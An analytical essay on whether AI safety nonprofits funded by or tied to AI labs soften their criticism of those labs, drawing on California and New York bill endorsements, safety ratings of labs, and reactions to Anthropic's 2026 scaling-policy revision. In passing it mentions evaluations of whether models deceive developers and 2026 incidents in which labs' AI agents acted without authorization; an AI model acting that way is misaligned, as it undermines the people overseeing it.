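When a nonprofit that depends on Anthropic supports a bill that Anthropic also supports, outsiders can't tell sincere agreement from a wish to keep the company happy. The two explanations predict different behavior only when the lab opposes a bill that the nonprofit's stated views would lead it to support. A nonprofit that fears the lab's reaction would then abstain or give the bill vague support instead of endorsing it.

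With enough bills, the double comparison would work here too. Suppose groups tied to a lab endorse 60% of the safety bills the lab supports and 30% of those it opposes, while untied groups endorse 60% and 55%. The tied groups' rate is 30 points lower for bills the lab opposes and the untied groups' rate is 5 points lower, so 25 points of the drop are specific to the tied groups. Selection could still explain some of this, because a lab may choose to work with groups that share its view of what makes a bad bill.

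SB 1047 fits this design poorly. OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic ended up on the same side as its supporters, so the natural test would use groups that depend on OpenAI but not on Anthropic. Such groups are hard to find. METR tests models from both companies, as does Apollo Research, a London organization that checks whether models deceive their users or developers. Coefficient's grantees are indirectly tied to Anthropic.

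The debate over the amendments offered the best test. For several weeks in the summer of 2024, anyone who wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division disagreed with Anthropic on a specific point. If Coefficient's grantees publicly defended the division less often than similar groups without that funding, that would be evidence of muted criticism. The committee lists can't show this because they only record positions on the whole bill. The Center for AI Safety told its newsletter readers what Anthropic had asked for and that Wiener had amended the bill partly in response. It didn't hide the company's role, but reporting a company's demands is milder than objecting to them.

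### SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed

In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on each new frontier model they release. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report certain dangers. Each company decides what its framework contains, but can face penalties for breaking it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "a very light-touch approach".

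The committee's list of supporters includes Anthropic and more than a dozen AI safety groups, among them AI Lab Watch and The Midas Project, which monitor the labs' conduct. In its support letter, Anthropic compared the bill's disclosure rules favorably with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Because Anthropic also backed the bill, the safety groups' endorsements are almost no help in testing whether ties to a lab mute criticism of it.

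Encode (2025) and 33 other groups wrote to the Assembly on August 7 to support a version of the bill that required outside audits from 2030. Amendments published in early September, just before the bill passed, removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. All 34 signers were still listed as supporters on September 11. They may have thought a weaker law was better than none, which would be reasonable. But the list may also mean very little, because the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. To look for muted criticism, a researcher would need to know which signers publicly regretted the loss of the audits, and whether any criticized Anthropic for endorsing the bill without the audits.

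The table shows ten well-known organizations. Their ties do not all date from the year of the bill. "Not listed" means only that the group does not appear on that list.

| Organization | Tie to a lab | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Indirect: Coefficient Giving has funded its sister charity | Sponsor | Sponsor | Not listed |
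| Encode (formerly Encode Justice) | None known | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Redwood Research | Indirect: Coefficient Giving. Direct: access from Anthropic and, in 2026, from OpenAI | Support | Support | Support |
| FAR AI | Indirect: Coefficient Giving | Support | Support | Not listed |
| MATS | Indirect: Coefficient Giving | Support | Support | Not listed |
| Future of Life Institute | Indirect: a co-founder invested in Anthropic | Support | Not listed | Support |
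| METR | Direct: access to models | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Apollo Research | Direct: access to models | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Indirect: Coefficient Giving. Its founder works at Google DeepMind | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Indirect: past grants from Coefficient Giving | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
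| *Source* | | Senate Judiciary Committee | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |

If ties to Anthropic kept groups quiet, some of Coefficient's grantees should have stayed off the SB 1047 lists and then joined Anthropic in supporting SB 53. None of the grantees in the table did this. Redwood supported both bills. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR AI and MATS supported SB 1047, the stricter bill, but do not appear on the SB 53 list. Staff changes may be part of the reason, since an organization's record on bills may change when the person who lobbies for it changes jobs. Nathan Calvin, for example, spoke for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but by August 2025 he was signing the SB 53 letter for Encode.

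### How to treat the groups that stayed out

METR, Apollo and GovAI appear on none of the three lists. METR and Apollo are evaluators that depend on labs for access, and neither took a side, while several groups that depend mainly on grants did. This fits the idea that access ties groups to labs more strongly than money does. But the comparison includes only two evaluators, and both have other reasons to avoid endorsing bills.

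Their absence from the SB 53 list is one reason for doubt, because supporting that bill would not have put them at odds with Anthropic. A general habit of staying out of legislation explains the absence better than a wish to avoid offending Anthropic in particular. That habit could still be a form of muting, because an evaluator that depends on several labs could decide to avoid all bills so that it never has to offend any of them. From the outside, that policy would look the same as one meant to protect the evaluator's reputation for neutrality, and only the people who adopted it can say why they did.

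Evaluators also stood to gain from SB 1047, because mandatory audits would have created demand for organizations that know how to test frontier models. A group like METR might reasonably have worried that an endorsement would look self-interested. In the Senate committee's analysis, however, the Center for AI Safety argues for the bill by quoting METR's warning that it was "no longer obvious" that more capable models would be unable to cause catastrophic harm. Coding METR as silent would correctly record that it didn't endorse the bill, but would miss that its work was used to argue for it.

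MIRI is also missing from the lists, but it is one of the labs' harshest critics, so fear of upsetting them is an unlikely explanation. Some of the most pessimistic people in the field think bills of this kind are far too weak to matter, and others don't work on state legislation. Absence alone is therefore poor evidence that an organization tied to a lab was afraid of upsetting it.

Sometimes a position missing from the SB 1047 lists appears elsewhere. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, isn't on either list, but the bill's sponsors offered its director, Stuart Russell, to reporters as an expert supporter.

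Charity law also discourages lobbying by limiting how much a charity can do. Most US research nonprofits are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, and the law doesn't define "substantial" precisely. A charity can instead choose a fixed limit of 20% of its first $500,000 in spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year.

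Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024. If all of that counted toward the calculation, its lobbying limit would have been about $295,000. Signing a letter takes a few hours of staff time, so the limit can't explain why an organization of that size would stay off a list of supporters. The limit could matter more for running a campaign. Some groups set up a separate 501(c)(4) organization, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. These organizations can lobby much more freely but can't offer donors the same tax deduction.

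The law may still make some groups cautious. A small nonprofit that has never chosen the fixed limit may not want to pay a lawyer to find out whether a letter is safe. Private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying, so a group funded mainly by restricted project grants may have little money to spend on it. GovAI and Apollo are British, which gives them less reason to take sides on California bills, but the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group, still supported SB 53.

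Abstentions are worth studying only when a group endorses bills that the lab it is tied to supports, but takes no position on bills the lab opposes. Two California bills are too few to establish such a pattern.

### The letter from lab employees

On September 9, 2024, current and former employees of the labs published a letter asking Newsom to sign SB 1047. The first version had 113 signers, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, which cites a count by the San Francisco Standard. Thirty-seven of them publicly contradicted their current employers, which opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Other signers, such as Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, worked for a company that had cautiously supported the bill.

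The letter warned that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including easier access to biological weapons. It also said that it is "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and guard against them, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*.

Salary and shares are about the strongest direct ties possible, so the letter shows that a strong tie doesn't always prevent dissent. It is weaker evidence of how often ties do prevent it. Google DeepMind had roughly 2,600 employees at the time, so its 19 signers were less than 1% of the staff. The rest includes people who opposed the bill, others who never saw the letter, and others who agreed with it but were afraid to sign. Some signers stayed anonymous, which suggests that at least a few expected that being named would hurt them.

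The quoted passages of the letter are also mild toward the companies. In them, the signatories support safety tests that several labs had already promised to do, and do not accuse any lab of wrongdoing. Someone willing to sign the letter might not be willing to say that their employer had broken a promise.

Individuals and organizations face different risks. An engineer who signs with a hundred colleagues is hard to single out, and California law bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities. Good engineers can also find other jobs. A nonprofit has no comparable protection if a lab stops giving it access or a funder doesn't renew its grant. Its director has to consider the whole staff's jobs before signing anything, and a few board members can veto a statement that most of the staff support. Ties to labs could therefore restrain an organization's official statements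 even when many of its staff speak freely. The employees' letter doesn't show whether this happens, because nearly all the evidence it provides is about individuals.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. About ten times as many people signed it as signed the 2024 letter. It's much easier to sign a statement that company leaders have signed, which may explain part of the difference. But AI had also become far more capable in those two years, opinions had changed, and the 2026 statement endorsed no specific bill.

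### New York's RAISE Act and the federal AI Action Plan

A better test would use a bill that a lab dislikes more than SB 53, debated at about the same time and followed by many of the same groups. New York's RAISE Act comes close. The state legislature had passed it by September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul later signed an amended version. The Assembly committee compared the version the legislature passed with SB 53. Both bills required large developers to have a safety framework and report serious incidents, but New York's was tougher in several ways. Companies would have had 72 hours to report most incidents instead of 15 days. The maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, compared with $1 million in California.

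A researcher could compare each organization's positions on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If a group supported SB 53 but said nothing about the RAISE Act, charity law, lack of time or a general reluctance to endorse bills could not easily explain its silence, though being based in California might. The researcher would first need to establish which labs opposed the New York bill and when they made that known, because a neutral lab would give its grantees little reason to hold back. No known study has made this comparison.

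Federal consultations could provide more data than bills. In early 2025 the White House asked for public comments on its AI Action Plan, a statement of the administration's AI policy, and received more than 10,000 from labs, safety groups, other companies and private citizens. Researchers at the Harvard Kennedy School have analyzed the submissions, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has built a database of them. No known analysis separates safety groups by who funds them.

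To test whether ties to labs affect a group's positions, a researcher would have to record each group's funders and other ties, with dates, and then find questions on which the labs disagreed with each other or with outside critics. OpenAI, for instance, asked for relief from state AI laws. If a safety group had defended state laws before it became tied to OpenAI, and then left them out of its comment, that would be suspicious. Agreement that AI is important and that the government should invest in research would not be evidence either way.

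Researchers could also score how similar the comments' text is, as Bertrand and colleagues did for federal rules. They would need to measure how much closer a tied group's comment is to its own lab's comment than to a rival lab's, then compare that difference with the same difference for untied groups. These scores miss omitted criticism, so human coders would need a list of points each group had made elsewhere to catch it.

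Most of the 10,000 comments did not come from AI safety organizations, and many of those that did came from groups with indirect ties to several labs. A careful comparison might include only a few dozen groups, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

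## Public criticism of the labs by funded and unfunded groups

Public statements about the labs should offer far more data than positions on legislation, because people in AI safety comment on the labs every day and only a few bills come up each year. However, no known study has compared how often funded and unfunded groups criticize the labs. The closest thing to a dataset is a list of critical statements that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) compiled to defend its grantees.

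### The Open Philanthropy list

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance and policy, wrote a public post in November 2024 to correct what he saw as misconceptions about them. He described the labs' safety precautions as inadequate. He said that several grantees regularly criticized leading AI companies in their official communications, as did many of the grantees' senior employees. He also said that organizations Open Philanthropy supported regularly argued for policies that nearly all the labs seemed to oppose. But he thought criticism of the companies "happens too infrequently".

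Several grantees backed SB 1047 despite objections from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which gives some support to the claim about policy. When some readers doubted the claim about criticism, Muehlhauser replied with a colleague's list of examples, which has 32 items. He withdrew two of them after a commenter pointed out that the authors worked for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded.

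Of the 30 remaining items, 27 are posts on X by 16 people. The others are an essay about Anthropic's research on what happens inside its models, an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff raise concerns, and a set of safety ratings from 2024. None of the 30 is an official statement by a grantee, and even the ratings are included only because individual grantees served as graders. The list therefore supports Muehlhauser's claim about senior employees, but not his claim about official communications.

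The posts are also less varied than one would expect from the total. FAR AI's chief executive wrote six, and three members of Open Philanthropy's own staff, who had no grant to lose, wrote another four.

X builds the time of publication into the number of each post, which gives a date for all 27:

| Dates in 2024 | Posts | People |
|---|---|---|
| February 12 and March 8 | 2 | 2 |
| May 17 to June 6 | 13 | 10 |
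| August 23 and September 9 | 2 | 2 |
| September 25 to October 1 | 8 | 7 |
| October 23 and December 7 | 2 | 2 |

Four weeks account for 21 of the 27 posts. On May 17, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company. On September 25, news broke that OpenAI planned to remove its nonprofit's control over the business, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 four days later. The timing suggests that OpenAI was the main target, though some of the posts may be about other things. For example, Anthropic published a major research paper on May 21, and the person who wrote the essay about Anthropic's research posted on X that day.

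If so, the list has little bearing on the tie that matters most for these grantees. By 2024 Open Philanthropy's closest connections were to Anthropic, and its seat on OpenAI's board had ended three years earlier. A grantee that wanted to please people close to Anthropic could have criticized OpenAI freely. Only the essay has Anthropic in its title.

The clusters raise another problem, because joining public criticism of a company takes less nerve than starting it. The Vox reporter who broke the May story was one of the two people Muehlhauser withdrew from the list, so an unfunded journalist started the criticism and funded people joined in. This is only one case, but a count that gives both kinds of statement equal weight could miss a real effect of funding. Researchers could record whether each criticism came before or after the first news reports.

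### Counting without a denominator

The list is a convenience sample, meaning that the collector gathered examples that were easy to find instead of drawing them at random. It can refute the universal claim that people with Open Philanthropy money never criticize labs, because that takes only one genuine example and the list has plenty.

It also gives some evidence against a cruder fear, that the funder punishes anyone who speaks out. FAR AI's chief executive had written all six of his posts by August 2024. In 2025 FAR AI secured more than $30 million in commitments, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving first among the principal supporters. Transformer, whose editor wrote two of the posts, still had Coefficient as its main funder in 2026. But these are two groups that did well. A fair test would follow every grantee whose staff criticized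 a lab, including any that lost funding, and would separate criticism of Anthropic from criticism of OpenAI.

The list can't show how often grantees criticize labs, because nobody recorded when they stayed silent. Suppose 300 funded people would each criticize a lab once a year if they had no ties. If the ties halved that rate, they would still make 150 criticisms a year. Someone looking for examples could find 30 in either case, and the two lists might look identical.

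The list also cannot show whether funded people criticize the labs less than unfunded people do. That would require a second list, compiled with the same effort, of statements by people without the funding. Researchers could do better by choosing the people first, from grant records and staff pages, and then reading everything each of them posted over a fixed period, because a sample built from criticism includes only critics.

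The corrections show how hard it is to code ties accurately. The original list had posts from 18 people. Two of them had no Open Philanthropy connection, and a third, Eric Neyman, was a borderline case. His employer, the Alignment Research Center, received a grant in 2022 but for a time avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of concerns about conflicts of interest. The funder's own staff made the list, so an outsider would probably make more mistakes.

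Muehlhauser's remark that criticism is too rare suggests a more useful test. After a senior member of Open Philanthropy's staff publicly asked for more criticism, grantees who had stayed quiet for fear of the organization's reaction had less reason to do so. If that fear was common, grantees should have become more critical after November 2024, compared with similar people who had other funders. If they did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because grantees might have doubted that the donors agreed with Muehlhauser. He and his colleagues recommended grants, but Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, paid for most of them. In the same post, he acknowledged that some organizations might prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies.

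### Official statements

Individual posts can't establish whether organizations hold back criticism in their official statements. The statements themselves would be better evidence, but no known study has counted them for funded and unfunded groups over the same period. The five groups in this table show why a simple count would be hard to interpret.

| Group | Funding and other links | Main public work |
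|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a fund set up by the labs | Technical research and workshops |
| Center for AI Safety | The Survival and Flourishing Fund; earlier grants from Coefficient. Its director advises xAI | Research, a newsletter and rankings of AI models |
| MIRI | Past grants from Coefficient. Two of its leaders have advised Jaan Tallinn on grants | Arguing for a halt to the development of superhuman AI |
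| The Midas Project | Its founder has sought donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund | Campaigns against AI companies and monitoring of their conduct |
| PauseAI US | Has sought donations on Manifund | Protests and lobbying for a pause |

FAR AI is the most clearly tied of the five groups. Its January 2026 announcement lists five principal supporters. Three of them, Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, get money from people who invested in Anthropic. A fourth, the AI Safety Fund, is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Labs including Anthropic and Google established that fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. FAR AI presents its variety of funders as a protection for its independence, and the variety does mean that losing any single grant would hurt less. But it offers less protection against a lab's displeasure,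 because four of the five supporters have some link to a frontier lab.

The announcement mentions frontier labs several times, always as companies that FAR AI hopes to influence or work with. A fundraising announcement is an unlikely place to attack AI companies, so this is little evidence of what FAR AI would publish elsewhere. But the contrast with its chief executive's six posts suggests a way to measure whether ties to labs mute criticism. Most organizations are blander than the people who run them. If ties to labs restrain official speech more than leaders' personal speech, this difference should be larger at tied groups than at untied ones. Comparing each leader with their own organization would also control for much of the variation in what groups believe about the labs.

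Whether a group counts as unfunded depends on the funder in question. The Center for AI Safety was no longer receiving Open Philanthropy money by late 2024, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $1.1 million to the center and $1.6 million to its Action Fund. That money comes from Tallinn, which ties the center indirectly to Anthropic. The director's role at xAI separately ties the center to one of Anthropic's competitors. If ties have any effect, the center has reasons to criticize both companies less.

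Tallinn's giving also suggests that money from an Anthropic investor doesn't necessarily favor groups that are mild toward the labs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of the twelve people who evaluated grants for him in 2025. They include Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, one of the labs' harshest critics. Tallinn's stated priorities include efforts to restrict AI. PauseAI US seems to have had no objection to taking his money. Its appeal on Manifund complained that "SFF main round did us dirty!", which implies that it had applied to the fund and been disappointed.

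Even with reliable information about funding, a count of critical statements would mostly reflect the kind of work each group does. The Midas Project exists to monitor AI companies, so it would criticize them more than FAR AI even if neither had ever received a grant. A fairer comparison would match groups that do the same work but have different funders, such as two watchdogs or two technical research groups, but few such pairs exist.

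Funders also help decide which kinds of group exist. Muehlhauser wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's AI funding had gone to training people and producing basic knowledge, not to advocating specific measures, because of uncertainty about the risks. Legislators and journalists will hear less criticism of the labs from a field built this way than from one with more watchdogs, even if no grantee mutes its criticism.

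### Who rates the labs

Ratings avoid some of these problems. Silence is much less of an issue because the rater asks the same questions about every company and can't quietly leave one out. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose July edition covers nine companies.

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. They used public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged those grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. These are the results for the top three companies:

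| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall score (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

The institute says it chose the experts partly for their lack of conflicts of interest. None of their published biographies mentions a job at a lab, but some of them have indirect ties. Robert Trager also holds a post at GovAI, which Coefficient funds. Several Open Philanthropy grantees graded the 2024 edition, according to Muehlhauser's list. The institute is also linked to Anthropic through its co-founder Tallinn. There may also be pressure to judge the labs more harshly, since Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which sponsored SB 1047 over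 OpenAI's opposition.

Seven people with different ties graded the same companies from the same evidence. Comparing their grades would come very close to the double comparison and would hold the evidence constant, which no count of public statements can do. However, the institute keeps individual grades confidential. If it published them with each grader's ties in place of their name, anyone could check whether graders linked to Anthropic favored it over OpenAI more than the others did. Seven graders are too few for a firm answer, but the institute has now published four editions, which would provide more grades to compare.

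The index counts some of the ties that worry critics in a lab's favor. One indicator credits labs for supporting outside safety research through funding, mentorship and access to their models, so a lab that spreads money and access widely will score better, all else equal. That may be reasonable, because outside researchers need access, but it means a high score isn't fully independent of a lab's ties to the field.

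This year's survey also asked companies about their financial, governance and commercial links to each outside evaluator that tested their models. The answers could help researchers code access ties like METR's, which don't appear in grant records.

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores only the written safety frameworks of twelve companies, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%. SaferAI has closer links to Anthropic than the Future of Life Institute does, because Tallinn is reportedly SaferAI's main funder and an Anthropic researcher advises it on method.

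### Do the ratings agree?

Every rating here puts Anthropic first:

| Rating | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, December 2024 | C | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | 34% | 33% |

The United Nations University reproduced the 2024 grades, and the 2025 figures come from the summer and winter editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). An earlier assessment of company safety policies by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also gave Anthropic the top score, 82%.

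If raters with different ties agree that Anthropic behaves somewhat better than OpenAI, then a group that treats Anthropic more gently may simply be responding to its conduct. But these raters' ties aren't very different. Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, co-founded one rater and funds another, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre, helped evaluate grants for him in 2025. The Leverhulme link is loose and came later, but a rater with no connection to any Anthropic investor would be more convincing.

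The ratings also share evidence. SaferAI supplied the Future of Life Institute's indicators for safety frameworks and the evidence behind them, although the institute's own panel did the grading. The institute also used benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, which publishes its own ranking of models. That ranking, described in the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, averages each model's results on six tests of high-risk behavior. Automated tests leave less room for favoritism than letter grades do, but favoritism could still affect which tests are chosen.

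The raters disagree about Meta, though, so they aren't simply copying one another. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%. The Future of Life Institute puts Meta behind, at 1.32 to 2.01, as did the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, at 5% to 20%. SaferAI attributes the difference to its focus on written commitments, which are more explicit in Meta's framework. The raters probably could have disagreed this much about Anthropic too, so their agreement there has some value as evidence.

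The size of Anthropic's lead is less certain than its rank. SaferAI gives equal weight to four parts of a framework. OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analyzing risks, while Anthropic scored higher on treating them and, by a wide margin, on governance. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, and the other three parts split the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. A friendly rater could therefore change the order by choosing different weights, without inflating any score. There is no evidence that SaferAI did this, and equal weights are an obvious choice. The rater with closer links to Anthropic also gave it the smaller lead, which is the opposite of what the muting hypothesis predicts. That comparison is rough, because SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 revision, while the institute's latest panel graded the company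 after it.

SaferAI has a clearer conflict of interest with G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and SaferAI discloses in a footnote that it helped write G42's framework. G42 could have scored well without favoritism, because a framework written with SaferAI's help would naturally contain what SaferAI looks for. The Future of Life Institute doesn't rate G42, so its index can't be used to check the score. SaferAI did publish a justification for every score, so readers can at least examine its reasoning.

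Letter grades can make small differences look larger. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the last two editions of the institute's index, but its score dropped by only 0.03. Anthropic's score fell by 0.01, and its grade stayed at C+. The institute also added two indicators and a new panelist between those editions, so changes this small mean very little.

The institute's panel criticized even Anthropic, which ranked first, for "questionable military engagements." Press coverage treated the index as a verdict on the whole industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on weakened commitments, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) focused on the low grades. But harshness toward every lab is weak evidence of whether ties to a lab mute criticism, because muting would show up in the differences between companies.

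The ratings are a rough guide to how much milder a well-informed group might reasonably be toward Anthropic. They would justify somewhat gentler criticism on governance, where Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the institute's index is largest. They wouldn't justify silence, or much difference on existential safety, where both companies got a D+. That category covers how companies plan to control systems that could match or exceed human abilities, which many AI safety organizations were founded to work on.

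## How different groups responded to the same events

Comparing how groups respond to a single event avoids many of the problems with counting a group's statements over a year. Every group sees the same document or accident on the same day, so differences in what they say can't come from differences in what the lab did. Silence is also easier to spot, as long as the researcher lists the groups before reading any responses.

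Groups responding to the same event still write for different readers, and a lab may have told some of them about it early. Each event also yields only one observation per group, and it has to be one the lab would rather not be criticized for. Two sets of events in 2026 qualify: Anthropic's revision of its main safety policy in February, and the incidents that summer in which labs' AI agents acted without authorization.

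### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

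The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved some former promises to the recommendations, including security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its models. It kept its existing safeguards and added a public Risk Report, due every three to six months, and a public Roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

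How much the February revision changed Anthropic's policy depends on how one reads an exception in the old version. If a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, but it would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Someone who thought this exception already made the promise conditional could see the revision as a more honest description of the same policy, while someone who read it as a clause for emergencies would see a broken promise, because Anthropic is now willing to reach the dangerous level first. Informed people with no ties to the company could disagree about this.

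### Short comments to reporters

METR responded fastest. Its policy director, Chris Painter, had reviewed a draft of the policy, and his comments appeared in Time's exclusive on the change, posted at 3 p.m. Eastern on February 24, according to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* repeats some of them. Painter liked the "transparent risk reporting and publicly verifiable safety roadmaps", but worried that the looser rules could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single step setting off an alarm. He also said the change showed that Anthropic believes methods for assessing and reducing risk aren't keeping pace with AI's capabilities, and that society isn't prepared for the possible catastrophes.

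Painter doesn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise in these remarks, and his most serious warning is about society as a whole. An organization protecting its access might choose this wording, but so might an evaluator that wants to sound neutral. METR also had a stake in the policy unrelated to access. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he and METR had developed and pitched the basic idea of such policies in 2023. METR may have felt let down when Anthropic abandoned a central part of the idea, or been reluctant to call its own idea a failure.

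Painter's speed isn't good evidence of independence either. He could comment within hours because Anthropic had let him see a draft, so the tie to Anthropic made his response faster.

Sarah Myers West is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit that often criticizes large technology companies. In remarks to a reporter that the institute reproduces on its website, she describes the old policy as a pledge to stop building AI if its capabilities outstripped Anthropic's ability to control it. She doesn't say whether she approves of the change. In the few sentences quoted from each group, METR, which depends on Anthropic for access, was more openly critical than a group with no known tie to the company. But reporters chose which remarks to print, and either speaker may have said harsher things that didn't appear.

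### Two longer responses

GovAI and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both responded at length, so their responses are easier to compare. GovAI has an indirect tie to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving. Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about AI and doesn't need a lab's permission to do his work.

GovAI's response was *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, though GovAI says its blog posts represent only their authors' views. The post was online by March 17, when they updated it. They describe their first reaction as "rather negative", mainly because losing the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after a closer look. They list six concerns and five reasons for optimism.

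They accept most of Anthropic's reasoning. As they see it, the company had three options. It could keep the commitment and either pause and fall behind, or rely on the exception and be tempted to claim that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer something in return. They prefer the last option, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

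They do criticize Anthropic, writing that it gave the impression of a binding commitment and "failed to correct that impression", and that under the new system it will mostly evaluate itself. They also say Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since its own argument implies that only regulation can solve the problem. They suggest it could commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability, and promise to work with independent reviewers.

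In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on April 1, Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises. But he wrote that it "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and that this would make it harder for others to trust the company or coordinate with it. In his view, a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't remove the harm of breaking it, and Anthropic's new commitments are only statements of intent.

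Williams and Freund agree with Mowshowitz more than the tone of their responses suggests. All three would rather Anthropic change a commitment openly than quietly ignore it, and they fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They disagree mainly about how firm the old promise was. Williams and Freund emphasize the exception, which made every commitment conditional in principle, while Mowshowitz emphasizes how Anthropic's employees described the policy to others.

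Much of his evidence comes from Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs online forums for the AI safety community. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He could report this only because he knew people there. Close personal ties can therefore provide evidence for criticism, even though they can also give someone a reason to hold it back.

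Mowshowitz also promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It's too early to say whether this pause will meet his conditions. But it lets us test praise as well as criticism, because if ties affect what groups say, tied groups should also praise the pause more warmly than untied groups with similar views.

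### The responses side by side

The table codes the responses on the same points. For MIRI, it uses a personal post by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Mowshowitz quotes.

| Respondent | Tie to a lab | Names a broken commitment? | Verdict | Accepts from Anthropic's case | Asks for | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (Painter) | Direct: access to models | No | Mixed | The value of risk reports and roadmaps | Nothing in the quoted remarks | Same day |
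| GovAI (Williams and Freund) | Indirect: Coefficient Giving | Says Anthropic dropped a commitment, and criticizes the impression it gave | Mixed, leaning positive | Most of it | A harder push for regulation, more unconditional commitments, work with outside reviewers | Within three weeks |
| AI Now Institute (Myers West) | None known | Describes the old pledge only | None | Nothing | Nothing | Undated |
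| Mowshowitz | No need for access | Yes | Harsh | That an open change is better than a hidden one | That Anthropic bear the cost of breaking its word | Five weeks |
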